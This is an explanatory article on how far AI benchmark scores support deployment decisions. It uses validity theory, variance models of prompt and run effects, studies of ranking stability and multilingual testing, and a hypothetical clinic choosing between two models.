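# Can one model evaluation justify a deployment decision? What a test result covers and how to state its limits

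## From a test score to a decision: the steps in between

An evaluation gives an AI model a score on fixed test items under fixed settings. A deployment decision is a choice to release, buy, switch to or withhold a model for a particular use. Companies and public bodies routinely base these decisions on evaluation scores, and the law has started to do so too. Several provisions of the European Union's AI Act incorporate benchmarks (standard evaluations that many models take), as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*.

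A test score summarizes how a model answered a list of questions, while a deployment decision concerns a product, the people who use it and what happens to them. Getting from one to the other takes several inferences, any one of which can fail even if the others hold. AI evaluators have few settled conventions for checking these inferences. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used that document to seek comments on a draft guide until March 2026. Educational testers have faced the same problem for much longer, and their theory of validity supplies most of the vocabulary for discussing it.

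### What goes into a score

The items of an evaluation are its questions or tasks. The prompt is the text that the evaluator wraps around each item, usually a template with instructions, perhaps a few worked examples, and a slot for the question. The settings specify the model's exact version, the temperature (how much randomness enters its choice of words), the tools it may call, and the token budget (the most tokens, or word pieces, it may use on a task). A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, using an answer key, a human rater or a second model as judge. An aggregate, usually a plain average, combines these numbers into one.

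Each of these is a test condition, meaning something the evaluator set and could have set differently. A reader who sees only a headline figure of 88% can't tell what any of these conditions were.

Carro and colleagues also distinguish the criterion, the quality the evaluator cares about, from the metric, the formula used as a proxy for it. An evaluator who confuses the two cannot ask whether the metric suits the criterion. An evaluation's evaluated axis is the one quality it scores, such as exam accuracy, refusal of harmful requests or user preference.

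Three kinds of deployment decision rely on scores: a buyer chooses between models, an organisation replaces a model or tool it already has, or a developer or regulator clears a model for release. There can be very few steps between the score and the decision. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that is considering giving a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant solves 89% of a set of programming problems and that engineers close tickets 32% faster. The company adds a comparison with its existing tool, and the resulting recommendation is to deploy, although nobody has asked how the assistant would affect junior engineers' skills or the security team's workload.

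In a hypothetical case, a network of clinics wants a chat service where patients can ask about symptoms and medicines. The patients write in English, Thai or Swahili, mostly on phones, so the clinics want short replies. The network must choose between two models, A and B. Its only evidence is an English multiple-choice medical exam, on which A scored 88% and B scored 84%, so it chooses A. The evaluator used one prompt and a generous token budget, which let both models reason at length before picking an option.

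### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treated interpreting a test score as making an argument, with the score as the premise and the decision as the conclusion. Anyone who relies on the score has to defend every assumption that connects the two. Validity therefore belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test itself.

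Kane's example is an algebra test used to place college students in either calculus or a remedial course. The obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the pass mark is sensible. But the scheme also assumes that the remedial course works, that students who pass the test would gain little from that course, and that sorting students is better than redesigning calculus so that all students can follow it. Improving the algebra questions would not show whether any of these further assumptions hold.

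The mature form of the argument has four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) lays them out for medical educators.

**Scoring** turns an answer into a number, on the assumption that the number captures what matters about the answer. This assumption can fail. The ImageNet Challenge, an image-recognition contest, gave credit if the right label was among a model's five guesses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier and two things likely to be in the street behind the dog gets none. The assumption is safer for a multiple-choice medical exam, provided that the answer key is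 right and the software reads the chosen letter correctly.

**Generalisation** is the step from the model's score on these items to the score it would get on other items, and under other conditions, that the evaluator could just as well have used. Kane observes that people say John got a 60 on the placement test, not that he got a 60 on 6 May, in auditorium B, with Professor Jones marking. People who leave out the date, the room and the marker are assuming that these make no difference.

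For test items the assumption has an exact form. Write ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) for the error of model f on item i, where xᵢ is the question and yᵢ the correct answer. The evaluation yields the average error on n items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

while the evaluator wants the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] over the whole population of such items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make R̂ a sound estimate of R. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out items that were in its training data. They must be independent draws from a single population. And there must be enough of them. Statisticians can do a good deal with this step: NIST has used regression models on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate such a generalised accuracy, along with its uncertainty and the difficulty of each item. But the conditions only justify conclusions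 about more questions of the same sort. A thousand further English exam questions would pin down R very well and leave Thai untouched.

**Extrapolation** goes from performance on the test to performance in real use. The behaviour of interest differs from the tested behaviour in ways that may matter, and the inference assumes that the relation between them is fairly well understood. For example, a college might conclude from a multiple-choice test taken in a single sitting that a student can use algebra in a calculus lecture in November. Kane admits that the line between extrapolation and generalisation is blurred, since testers hardly ever draw a random sample from the population they care about.

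The **decision** step goes from expected performance to action. It depends on values as well as facts, because someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is highly reliable and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer, so the earlier inferences look good. Yet by 2016 doctors no longer widely recommended it for screening, because results were often high in men without cancer, the test led to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it found often did not improve outcomes. It remained useful for monitoring patients after treatment. For machine-learning benchmarks, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask at this step that the decision rule reflect what people actually gain or lose, be fair across subgroups, and have no harmful effects on the wider system.

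Strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another, so mixed verdicts should not be averaged into "mostly valid". *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services from benchmark scores, audits all four inferences against criteria registered in advance. Scoring failed because six of the nine benchmarks that the audit could test behaved differently for models from different release years, a pattern consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Generalisation was not established. Extrapolation passed, partly because measured capability rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.88). That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any measure of AI progress would rise with release date, whether or not test questions had leaked.

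Even when each step from a test score to a decision is well supported, the steps together may not justify the decision. Reynolds (2026) discusses this problem in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Suppose that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the evaluator supplies the source texts, and that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. The tool might still overlook a controlling case on 20% of requests without inventing anything. One reviewed memo in five would then be defective, though both findings would remain true, because neither study looked for omissions. Reynolds therefore compares the end of one step with the start of the next on five points: the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The clinics' exam and chat service differ on all five.

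### Construct validity and external validity

The reasoning from a test score to a decision most often fails on construct validity or external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) expresses these as the questions "Are we measuring what we claim to measure?" and "To whom and where do findings generalize?"

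Neither guarantees the other. An English exam could be an excellent measure of medical knowledge in English and a poor guide to the same model's knowledge in Swahili, which is a failure of external validity. Or A's lead might hold in all three languages and under every prompt, while having little to do with whether a worried parent gets usable advice. That is a failure of construct validity if the network reads the exam as a test of advice-giving, and language-model benchmarks often have this weakness. (Usage varies. The psychologist Samuel Messick counted external validity as part of construct validity.)

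Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a test made for humans stays valid when an AI system takes it. A medical exam works reasonably well for doctors partly because the candidates have also spent years with patients. A doctor who knows the right dose will usually also notice when a patient has misunderstood a question. A language model may have the first ability without the second, so its score on the same exam may mean less.

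### "Good enough" and "better than"

A claim about a model can be absolute (it is safe enough, or accurate enough) or comparative (it is better than another model). Clearing a model for release needs an absolute claim, while replacing a model that already works acceptably may need only a comparative one. In choosing between two models, the clinics also assume that at least one is fit to advise patients, which is an absolute claim.

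The two claims fail for different reasons, which a little algebra brings out. Write the score of model m under condition c as

S(m, c) = μ + αₘ + β꜀ + γₘ꜀

where μ is the overall average, αₘ is how much better or worse the model is in general, β꜀ is how much easier or harder the condition is for every model, and γₘ꜀ is the interaction, the part of the score that depends on this model meeting this condition. Subtract B's score from A's under the same condition and β꜀ disappears. What remains is (α_A − α_B) + (γ_A꜀ − γ_B꜀). A condition that hurts all models equally can therefore ruin an absolute claim and leave the ranking, the order in which the evaluation places the models, exactly as it was. Only interactions can change the ranking.

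Suppose the clinics would accept 75% accuracy, and suppose two different things that might happen when the same questions arrive in Swahili:

| Condition | Model A | Model B | Does A reach 75%? | Is A ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam | 88% | 84% | yes | yes |
| Swahili, if both lose 20 points | 68% | 64% | no | yes |
| Swahili, if A loses 10 and B loses 4 | 78% | 80% | yes | no |

Measured cases often resemble the middle row. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original recipe, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed intact. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model classifies images better much more firmly than claims about error rates. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, similarly reports that scores changed considerably between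 conditions, but describes the overall ranking as stable.

Calling rankings "stable" is a judgement, though. *GYROval* calls its rankings stable based on an agreement of 0.686, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. Earlier work on personality traits found nearly the same agreement, an average of 0.66, but concluded that rankings do not carry over from one context to another.

A buyer comparing two models can't rely on a stable leaderboard either. The experiments in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-item test sets from one large pool, with four different mixes of subject matter and 100 repetitions. Changing the mix could reverse the order of a particular pair, and change which model a buyer would select, even when the broad shape of the leaderboard stayed the same. The clinics are choosing between two models, so only the order of that pair matters to them.

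So the reliability of an evaluation depends on the claim it is used to support. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) defines the reliability of a ranking as σ²ₒ / (σ²ₒ + σ²_δ), where σ²ₒ is the variance due to lasting differences between the things ranked and σ²_δ is the variance from everything else that could reorder them. The paper applies this definition to benchmarks for AI agents, where each model works through a scaffold, meaning everything built around a model in a product, such as its system prompt, memory and tools. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves, using the same data, had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. A buyer can therefore trust the leaderboard position of a pair when installing that exact pair, but the position may say very little about how the model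 would rank with a new scaffold.

### The leaps in the clinics' choice

When the network picks A on the strength of 88 against 84, it makes at least six inferential leaps:

1. **From one exam and one prompt to other questions and other wordings.** No patient will type a tidy case history followed by five options.
2. **From English to Thai and Swahili.** The exam contains no item in either language, so the network has no evidence on how much each model loses there, or whether A loses more.
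3. **From a generous token budget to short replies.** A may owe its four-point lead to long reasoning that the chat service will cut off.
4. **From exam accuracy to good advice.** Good advice includes plain wording, and knowing when to stop answering and send someone to hospital.
5. **From the model alone to a product with patients.** The service will wrap A in a scaffold that the exam never involved, and patients leave things out, misread replies and act on them; scores tend to fall once real users take part.
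6. **From performance to purchase.** The network assumes that 88% on this exam is good enough, that A's errors are no more dangerous than B's, and that a chat service is a better use of the money than another nurse on the phone.

The first three steps involve generalisation, the next two involve extrapolation, and the last is part of the decision itself. All six could happen to hold for the network, and A might be the right choice. But whatever the models scored, the exam could not provide evidence for five of the steps. It supports only the step to other questions, and only to the extent that those questions resemble the ones on the exam.

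## Generalising from one prompt or one set of test items

The clinics generalised from one exam and one prompt to other questions and other wordings. Psychologists used to make the same kind of inference routinely, and Herbert H. Clark criticised it in his 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Clark's central thought experiment, which he took from an earlier paper by Coleman.

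Suppose people spell English nouns and verbs equally well. Experimenter A thinks nouns are easier. She tests a group of participants on a random selection of nouns and verbs, and they do better on the nouns by a statistically significant margin. Experimenter B thinks verbs are easier, uses a different list, and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but any short list of nouns will happen to be a little easier or harder than any short list of verbs, and a large enough group of participants will make that chance difference statistically significant. Testing more people on the same words only makes each experimenter more confident in a false conclusion.

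The mistake is to treat the words as a fixed effect, as if the words on the list were the only ones that mattered, while drawing a conclusion about all nouns and verbs. For that conclusion, the words are a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger population, and another sample could contradict the result. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to measure how much this mistake matters. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test meant to give a false positive one time in twenty could give one half the time.

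### The fallacy in a test of GPT-4

In an AI evaluation, both the test items and the prompt can play the same role as Clark's word list. Ball and colleagues gave GPT-4 random lists of mangoes and peaches and asked how many times "mango" appeared, using 500 fresh lists for each condition. They put the question before the list in one wording and after it in the other. They also tried the original wording with the more unusual words "airedale" and "aspidistra", and with lists that were about 70% mangoes.

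| List length | Question first | List first | Airedale/aspidistra | 70% mangoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |

For lists of 20, moving the question changed accuracy by 28 points. The usual 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N) for accuracy q on N trials, is only about 4.4 points here. That formula accounts only for random variation in which lists were drawn, so it gives a lower bound on the real uncertainty. An evaluator also couldn't correct for these changes by adding a constant, because extra mangoes lowered GPT-4's accuracy on lists of 10 and 20 but raised it on lists of 30.

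GPT-4 is several generations old, so its trouble counting mangoes is weak evidence of how well current models count. The statistical point doesn't depend on the model, though. Ball and colleagues conclude that intuitions from dealing with people are a poor guide to which changes should make no difference to a language model.

### A variance model for scores

When the condition is a prompt, the formula for a model's score under a condition needs one more term: run noise, the variation that remains when an evaluator repeats an identical test, because language models choose their words partly at random. The score of model m with prompt j on run k is then

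Yₘⱼₖ = μ + αₘ + βⱼ + γₘⱼ + εₘⱼₖ

with ε for the run noise and the other terms as before, so that β now belongs to the prompt and γ to the pairing of model and prompt. Treat each of the last four terms as a random draw, and write V_model, V_prompt, V_interaction and V_noise for their variances.

Now suppose that an evaluator gives every model the same p prompts, runs each prompt r times, and averages. The average contains p separate draws of the interaction but p × r draws of the noise. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance between models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models:

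G = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction/p + V_noise/(p × r))

This is the ranking reliability that Hardy and colleagues used, with the error variance written out. It is roughly the expected correlation between these scores and those from a second evaluation with new prompts. V_prompt does not appear because it cannot change the ranking.

In an invented example, the variances for model, model-prompt interaction and noise are 16, 9 and 4 squared percentage points. Their square roots give the typical size of each effect. Models typically score 4 points above or below the average, a given prompt shifts a model's score by about 3 points relative to the other models, and a rerun shifts it by about 2.

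| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 / (16 + 9 + 4) | 0.55 |
| 1 | 10 | 16 / (16 + 9 + 0.4) | 0.63 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 / (16 + 4.5 + 0.4) | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1 | 16 / (16 + 0.9 + 0.4) | 0.92 |

The last three designs require the same amount of testing. Repeating one prompt ten times hardly raises G. With infinitely many repeats, the evaluator would know precisely how the models compare on that prompt, but G would still be only 16/25, or 0.64.

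Repeating a test can also make it look more reliable than it is, if the scores barely change between runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data in which language models grade learners' written English. Repeated runs of a single set-up scored about 0.93 on a standard measure of agreement between raters. But the generalizability coefficient for a single run of that set-up was 0.74, because the learners would have been ranked differently with other prompts and other grading models. Five runs raised the coefficient to 0.78, while one run each of four prompts raised it to 0.84.

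### Measured variances

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues estimated all four variances from real outputs. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each, and used software to score the originality of the ideas. The choice of model explained 40.9% of the variance in originality, the prompt 36.4%, their interaction 12.1% and run noise 10.6%.

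With these figures, the formula gives a G of 0.64 for one prompt run once, 0.77 for one prompt run a hundred times, and 0.95 for ten prompts run once each. So ten outputs, one from each of ten prompts, would rank the models more reliably than a hundred outputs from one prompt.

Absolute claims are much less reliable, because the prompt's general easiness also counts as error. Kishore gives the formula for the dependability coefficient, which adds V_prompt/p to the denominator. For the originality figures, the coefficient is 0.41 with one prompt and one run, and a hundred runs raise it only to 0.46. If someone used one prompt to judge whether a model's ideas were original enough, the result would mostly reflect the prompt.

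For the number of ideas per answer, by contrast, the prompt explained only 4.2% of the variance and run noise explained 33.7%, which leaves about 11% for the interaction. Ten runs of one prompt would raise G from 0.54 to 0.78. How much repeated runs help therefore depends on how large run noise is relative to the interaction, and that differs between two measures taken from the same answers.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of rewording alone, because the ten prompts used by Haase and colleagues included a creative persona, a worked example and instructions to reason step by step, as well as small changes of phrasing. Every prompt was also about a plastic bottle, so the results don't show whether the models would rank the same way if asked about bricks.

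Estimates of G can be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the method to the safety scores of five models across four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, so a model's relative safety depended heavily on which benchmark was used. But the re-analyses put G at 0.58, 0.37 or 0.00, depending on which data they kept and how they fitted the statistical model, and all three intervals included zero. Five or six models are too few to estimate G precisely.

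*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink as an evaluator adds items, prompts or runs from errors due to a single choice, such as the temperature or the scoring method. Adding a thousand questions will not remove the effect of using only one scoring method. The evaluator has to try other methods, or at least report how much the result depends on that choice.

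### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Test items raise the same problem as prompts. Each model does better than its rivals on some questions, so a new set of questions would favour different models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the benchmark's own questions, from generalised accuracy over the whole population of similar questions.

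The best estimate of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy may be the same 88%, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. If a model always gave the same answers, one run would measure its benchmark accuracy exactly. Generalised accuracy has additional uncertainty because the test could have contained different questions. The error bar that evaluators usually print is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. It is valid for generalised accuracy but, according to NIST, too wide for benchmark accuracy.

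A generalised linear mixed model estimates generalised accuracy more precisely. In its simplest form,

log(P / (1 − P)) = θₘ + bᵢ

where P is the probability that model m answers question i correctly, θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's easiness. The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed effects (the particular models under comparison) with random ones (the questions). Instead of treating each bᵢ as an isolated fact about one question, the statistician assumes that all of them come from a bell curve and estimates how wide it is. Averaging P over the whole curve then gives the expected accuracy on questions like these, including ones that nobody has written yet. The price is an extra assumption about how easiness is distributed, which the statistician can partly check against the data.

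Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (assorted reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The mixed model's accuracy estimates were similar to plain averages, with narrower error bars. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Like Clark's two experimenters, an evaluator could truthfully report that one model beat the other on that test and still have no good evidence that it would do so on another test of the same kind.

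The method can also show whether adding questions or repeating runs would help more. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the first, word problems about small tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but their success varied a lot from question to question, so more questions would help most. On the second, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, success varied less from question to question and the answers to any one question were less consistent, so more runs would help most.

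For the clinics, the number of questions needed to confirm a lead of 88% to 84% depends on how often only one of the two models is right. If A alone is right on 10% of questions and B alone on 6%, it takes about 380 questions for the lead to pass the usual 5% significance test. If those figures are 6% and 2%, it takes about 190.

A dispute over models' mathematical reasoning depended on this kind of calculation. In 2025 Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made by changing the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics problems to produce 50 variants of each. Accuracy fell on the variants across 25 models, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Variants of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so the 5,000 variants provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated problems would.

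In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and analysed the results with a mixed-effects model that gave each original problem its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Długosz and colleagues also tried four new layouts for the worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of them.

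A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 problems may be too few to detect a small one. All 20 models also had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest models. But it does weaken the original conclusion about language models in general. The decline across all 25 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants.

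### How often a new prompt changes the ranking

Some studies suggest that model rankings are very fragile. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ran 12 models through 26 configurations of the testing software and found that four different models came first at least once. One of them, mixtral-8x7b, was eleventh under the reference configuration. The paper also compared each pair of neighbours on the leaderboard using only the questions on which neither model's answer ever changed between configurations. Every pair tied on those questions, so the neighbours' order depended entirely on questions where the configuration could change an answer.

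Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report that a single change that keeps a question's meaning alters the ranking of models in 63% of cases. That is less dramatic than it sounds. Six models form 15 pairs, and one swapped pair is enough to alter the ranking. The losses they measured for each kind of change are more useful to a buyer, because they show which changes affect all models alike. Each figure is the largest loss within its group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

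| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Range over all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 6.5 to 9.4 |
| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 21.6 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 to 5.7 |

Typos lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so they cast more doubt on a claim that a model is good enough than on a claim that it is better than another. Stray characters barely affected some models but lowered one small model's score by more than 20 points. Paraphrases had little effect on seven of the eight models, but GPT-5 lost about five points more than Claude Opus 4.5, a gap larger than A's lead over B. Newer models have since replaced both. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so some of the measured instability may be random variation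 between runs.

Prompt wording had a smaller effect in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026). *MÖVE* had 15 models summarise 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts, ranging from a bare instruction to a detailed request for four named sections. (The paper prints the bare instruction as "Translate the following text", presumably a mistake for "summarise".) A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Part of this variation was common to the models, as the average score rose by 0.021 from the least to the most specific prompt.

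Individual models moved by up to seven places when the prompt changed. Dalerci and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap is (1 − τ)/2, so their average τ of 0.683 means that about 16% of pairs changed order from one prompt to another. Most swaps were in the middle of the table, where a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model past several others. The top and bottom groups stayed apart under all three prompts, and Dalerci and colleagues advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

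The same pattern appears when evaluators reword the instructions to a model that acts as judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested six models with 12 judge prompts and found an average τ of 0.89, which means about one pair of models in eighteen swapped order. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared four models under five judge prompts, found a τ of only 0.18 when the judge had to decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. At that τ, about 41% of pairs swap, close to the 50% expected from ranking the models at random. Its rankings were more stable when the judge scored summaries or dialogue, so stable rankings on one task don't guarantee stable rankings on another.

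Choosing a prompt because of its results can also change how models rank. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used the best-performing prompt for each of six models, and the ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks, although the overall leader stayed the same. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated a developer who gives only one model its best prompt and tests its rivals with their default prompts. Even this mild favouritism changed the ranking of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for use in search. A developer could do this in good faith by reporting the prompt that had worked best during development.

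The prompt that scores best may do so only because of which test items were chosen. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of three small models, on five different samples of questions. The overall rankings often agreed well, but with 200 questions per sample, each model had between three and five different winning prompts across the five samples. Two rankings can therefore be highly correlated and still disagree about first place, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. The study ranked prompts within each model, so it does not show that the models themselves would change places.

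Changing the test items can also change which models rank highest. When Dalerci and colleagues dropped their own German government datasets and ranked 39 models on public data alone, the question-answering ranking still correlated at 0.877 with the ranking based on all the datasets. But 16 models moved by five places or more, and only six of the top ten stayed in the top ten. Some of this movement may be noise, since at least one of their own datasets was much smaller than the public ones.

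When the top models on a leaderboard are close, a few votes can decide which one leads. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examined a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of answers, and found that removing two of the 57,477 votes changed the leader. Those were the two most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost certainly have made no difference. With the second-placed model excluded, 38 votes had to be removed to change the leader.

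### When one prompt separates two models

The variance model gives a rule for a given pair. The lead of one model over another has a standard error of

√(2 × (V_interaction/p + V_noise/(p × r)))

and a lead of about twice that is unlikely to be an accident of the prompts and runs. With the invented variances of 9 and 4, one prompt and one run can separate two models that are at least 10 points apart. Ten runs of the same prompt lower this only to 8.5 points, while ten prompts with one run each lower it to 3.2. The clinics' lead of 4 points would pass only the last test. It would also need enough questions behind it, since these figures leave out the luck of the items.

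An evaluator cannot estimate V_interaction from one prompt. If A leads on the only prompt in the test, there is no way to tell how much of that lead would remain with different wording. The estimate has to come from another source, such as published results on a similar task or a pilot that runs several prompts on some of the questions. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, because a variance estimated from three or four is very uncertain.

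The evaluator must also decide which prompts count as alternatives. Including a rewording that adds a requirement exaggerates the effect of prompt wording, because it changes the test itself. Using only near-copies of one prompt hides the effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* says that variants should keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring the same.

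One prompt is also enough, even when one model leads by only a small margin, if the product will only ever use that prompt. A company that sorts invoices with one locked instruction doesn't need to know how the models would compare under another. The prompt is then a fixed effect, and the interaction between model and prompt is part of what the company wants to measure, so it makes sense to spend money on more invoices and more runs. If the company later edits the instruction, it has to test again.

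The clinics are only partly in this position. They will write the system prompt, so they can keep it fixed and test both models with it. But their patients will write the questions, with typos and missing details, so the wording will be a random effect however carefully the clinics prepare. A test with one system prompt and many patient-like phrasings of each question would fit the service much better than the exam did. Its result would still hold only for English and for the test's token budget, which have interactions of their own.

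## Generalising from one language

The clinics' exam was in English, but many of their patients will write in Thai or Swahili. In the variance model, a language is another condition with its own interaction, so switching to Swahili could change which model performs better as well as how well each one performs.

### Why a score changes with the language

A score can change with the language for at least five reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

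A model may understand one language less well than another. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver translated 500 maths problems into 11 languages. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, both small open models. A maths problem has the same answer everywhere, so missing local knowledge can't explain the fall. But English isn't always a model's best language. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) cites a study of 26 languages in which models were generally better at finding information in long texts in Romance languages, Polish and Russian than in English.

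A model may also interpret a question correctly but lack the local information needed to answer it. Whether a pharmacist may sell a medicine without a prescription depends on the country, for example, and a question in Swahili could be about a patient in Kenya or Tanzania.

The translation may have altered the question. Models that translate safety tests sometimes refuse to translate a harmful request, or soften it, which makes the translated test easier to pass. Al Sahili and colleagues also found that 1.2% of the translated items they audited still had their test content in English, despite having passed the automatic format checks.

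Developers may have done most of their safety training in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can differ between harmful and harmless requests in a lower-resource language (one with little training text) even when the model answers the harmful ones. Better comprehension of the language would not fix these failures.

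If a second model grades the answers, it may grade some languages more generously or less accurately than others. A difference in grading then looks like a difference in the tested model's ability.

### Asking the same exam questions in two languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that helps to separate a model's language ability from its knowledge. It contains over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, drawn from local school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. About 78% of the questions were previously unpublished. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English, so an evaluator can put the same question to a model in the original language and in English.

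GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require:

- **Region-agnostic** questions have the same answer everywhere, like a physics problem.
- **Region-conditional** questions have answers that depend on the country, such as speed limits and prescription rules.
- **Region-anchored** questions concern well-documented facts about a place, such as a major war.
- **Region-embedded** questions concern facts found mainly in local sources, such as the name of a folk instrument.

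These are the average accuracies of five of the 23 models, with every language counting equally:

| Model | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 38.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.7% | 47.0% |

The best commercial models did better in the original language, while most open-weight models did better in English. The choice of language can therefore change which of two models scores higher. Apertus-70B scored 3.8 points higher than Llama 3.1-8B in the original languages and 3.1 points lower in English.

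The English scores probably understate the strong models' knowledge. Gemini scored 5.6 points lower in English even on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge should make no difference. About one question in eight is about language or linguistics, and a question about Bengali grammar may not make much sense in English. Romanou and colleagues also did not have people check all the translations.

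Local knowledge was a weakness for every model. The four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. On 13.6% of the questions in these two groups, the models collectively did no better than chance in either language. That share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. Romanou and colleagues interpret these failures as missing knowledge. But for both countries, the models scored significantly below chance on about half of these questions, which could also result from misleading options or wrong answer keys.

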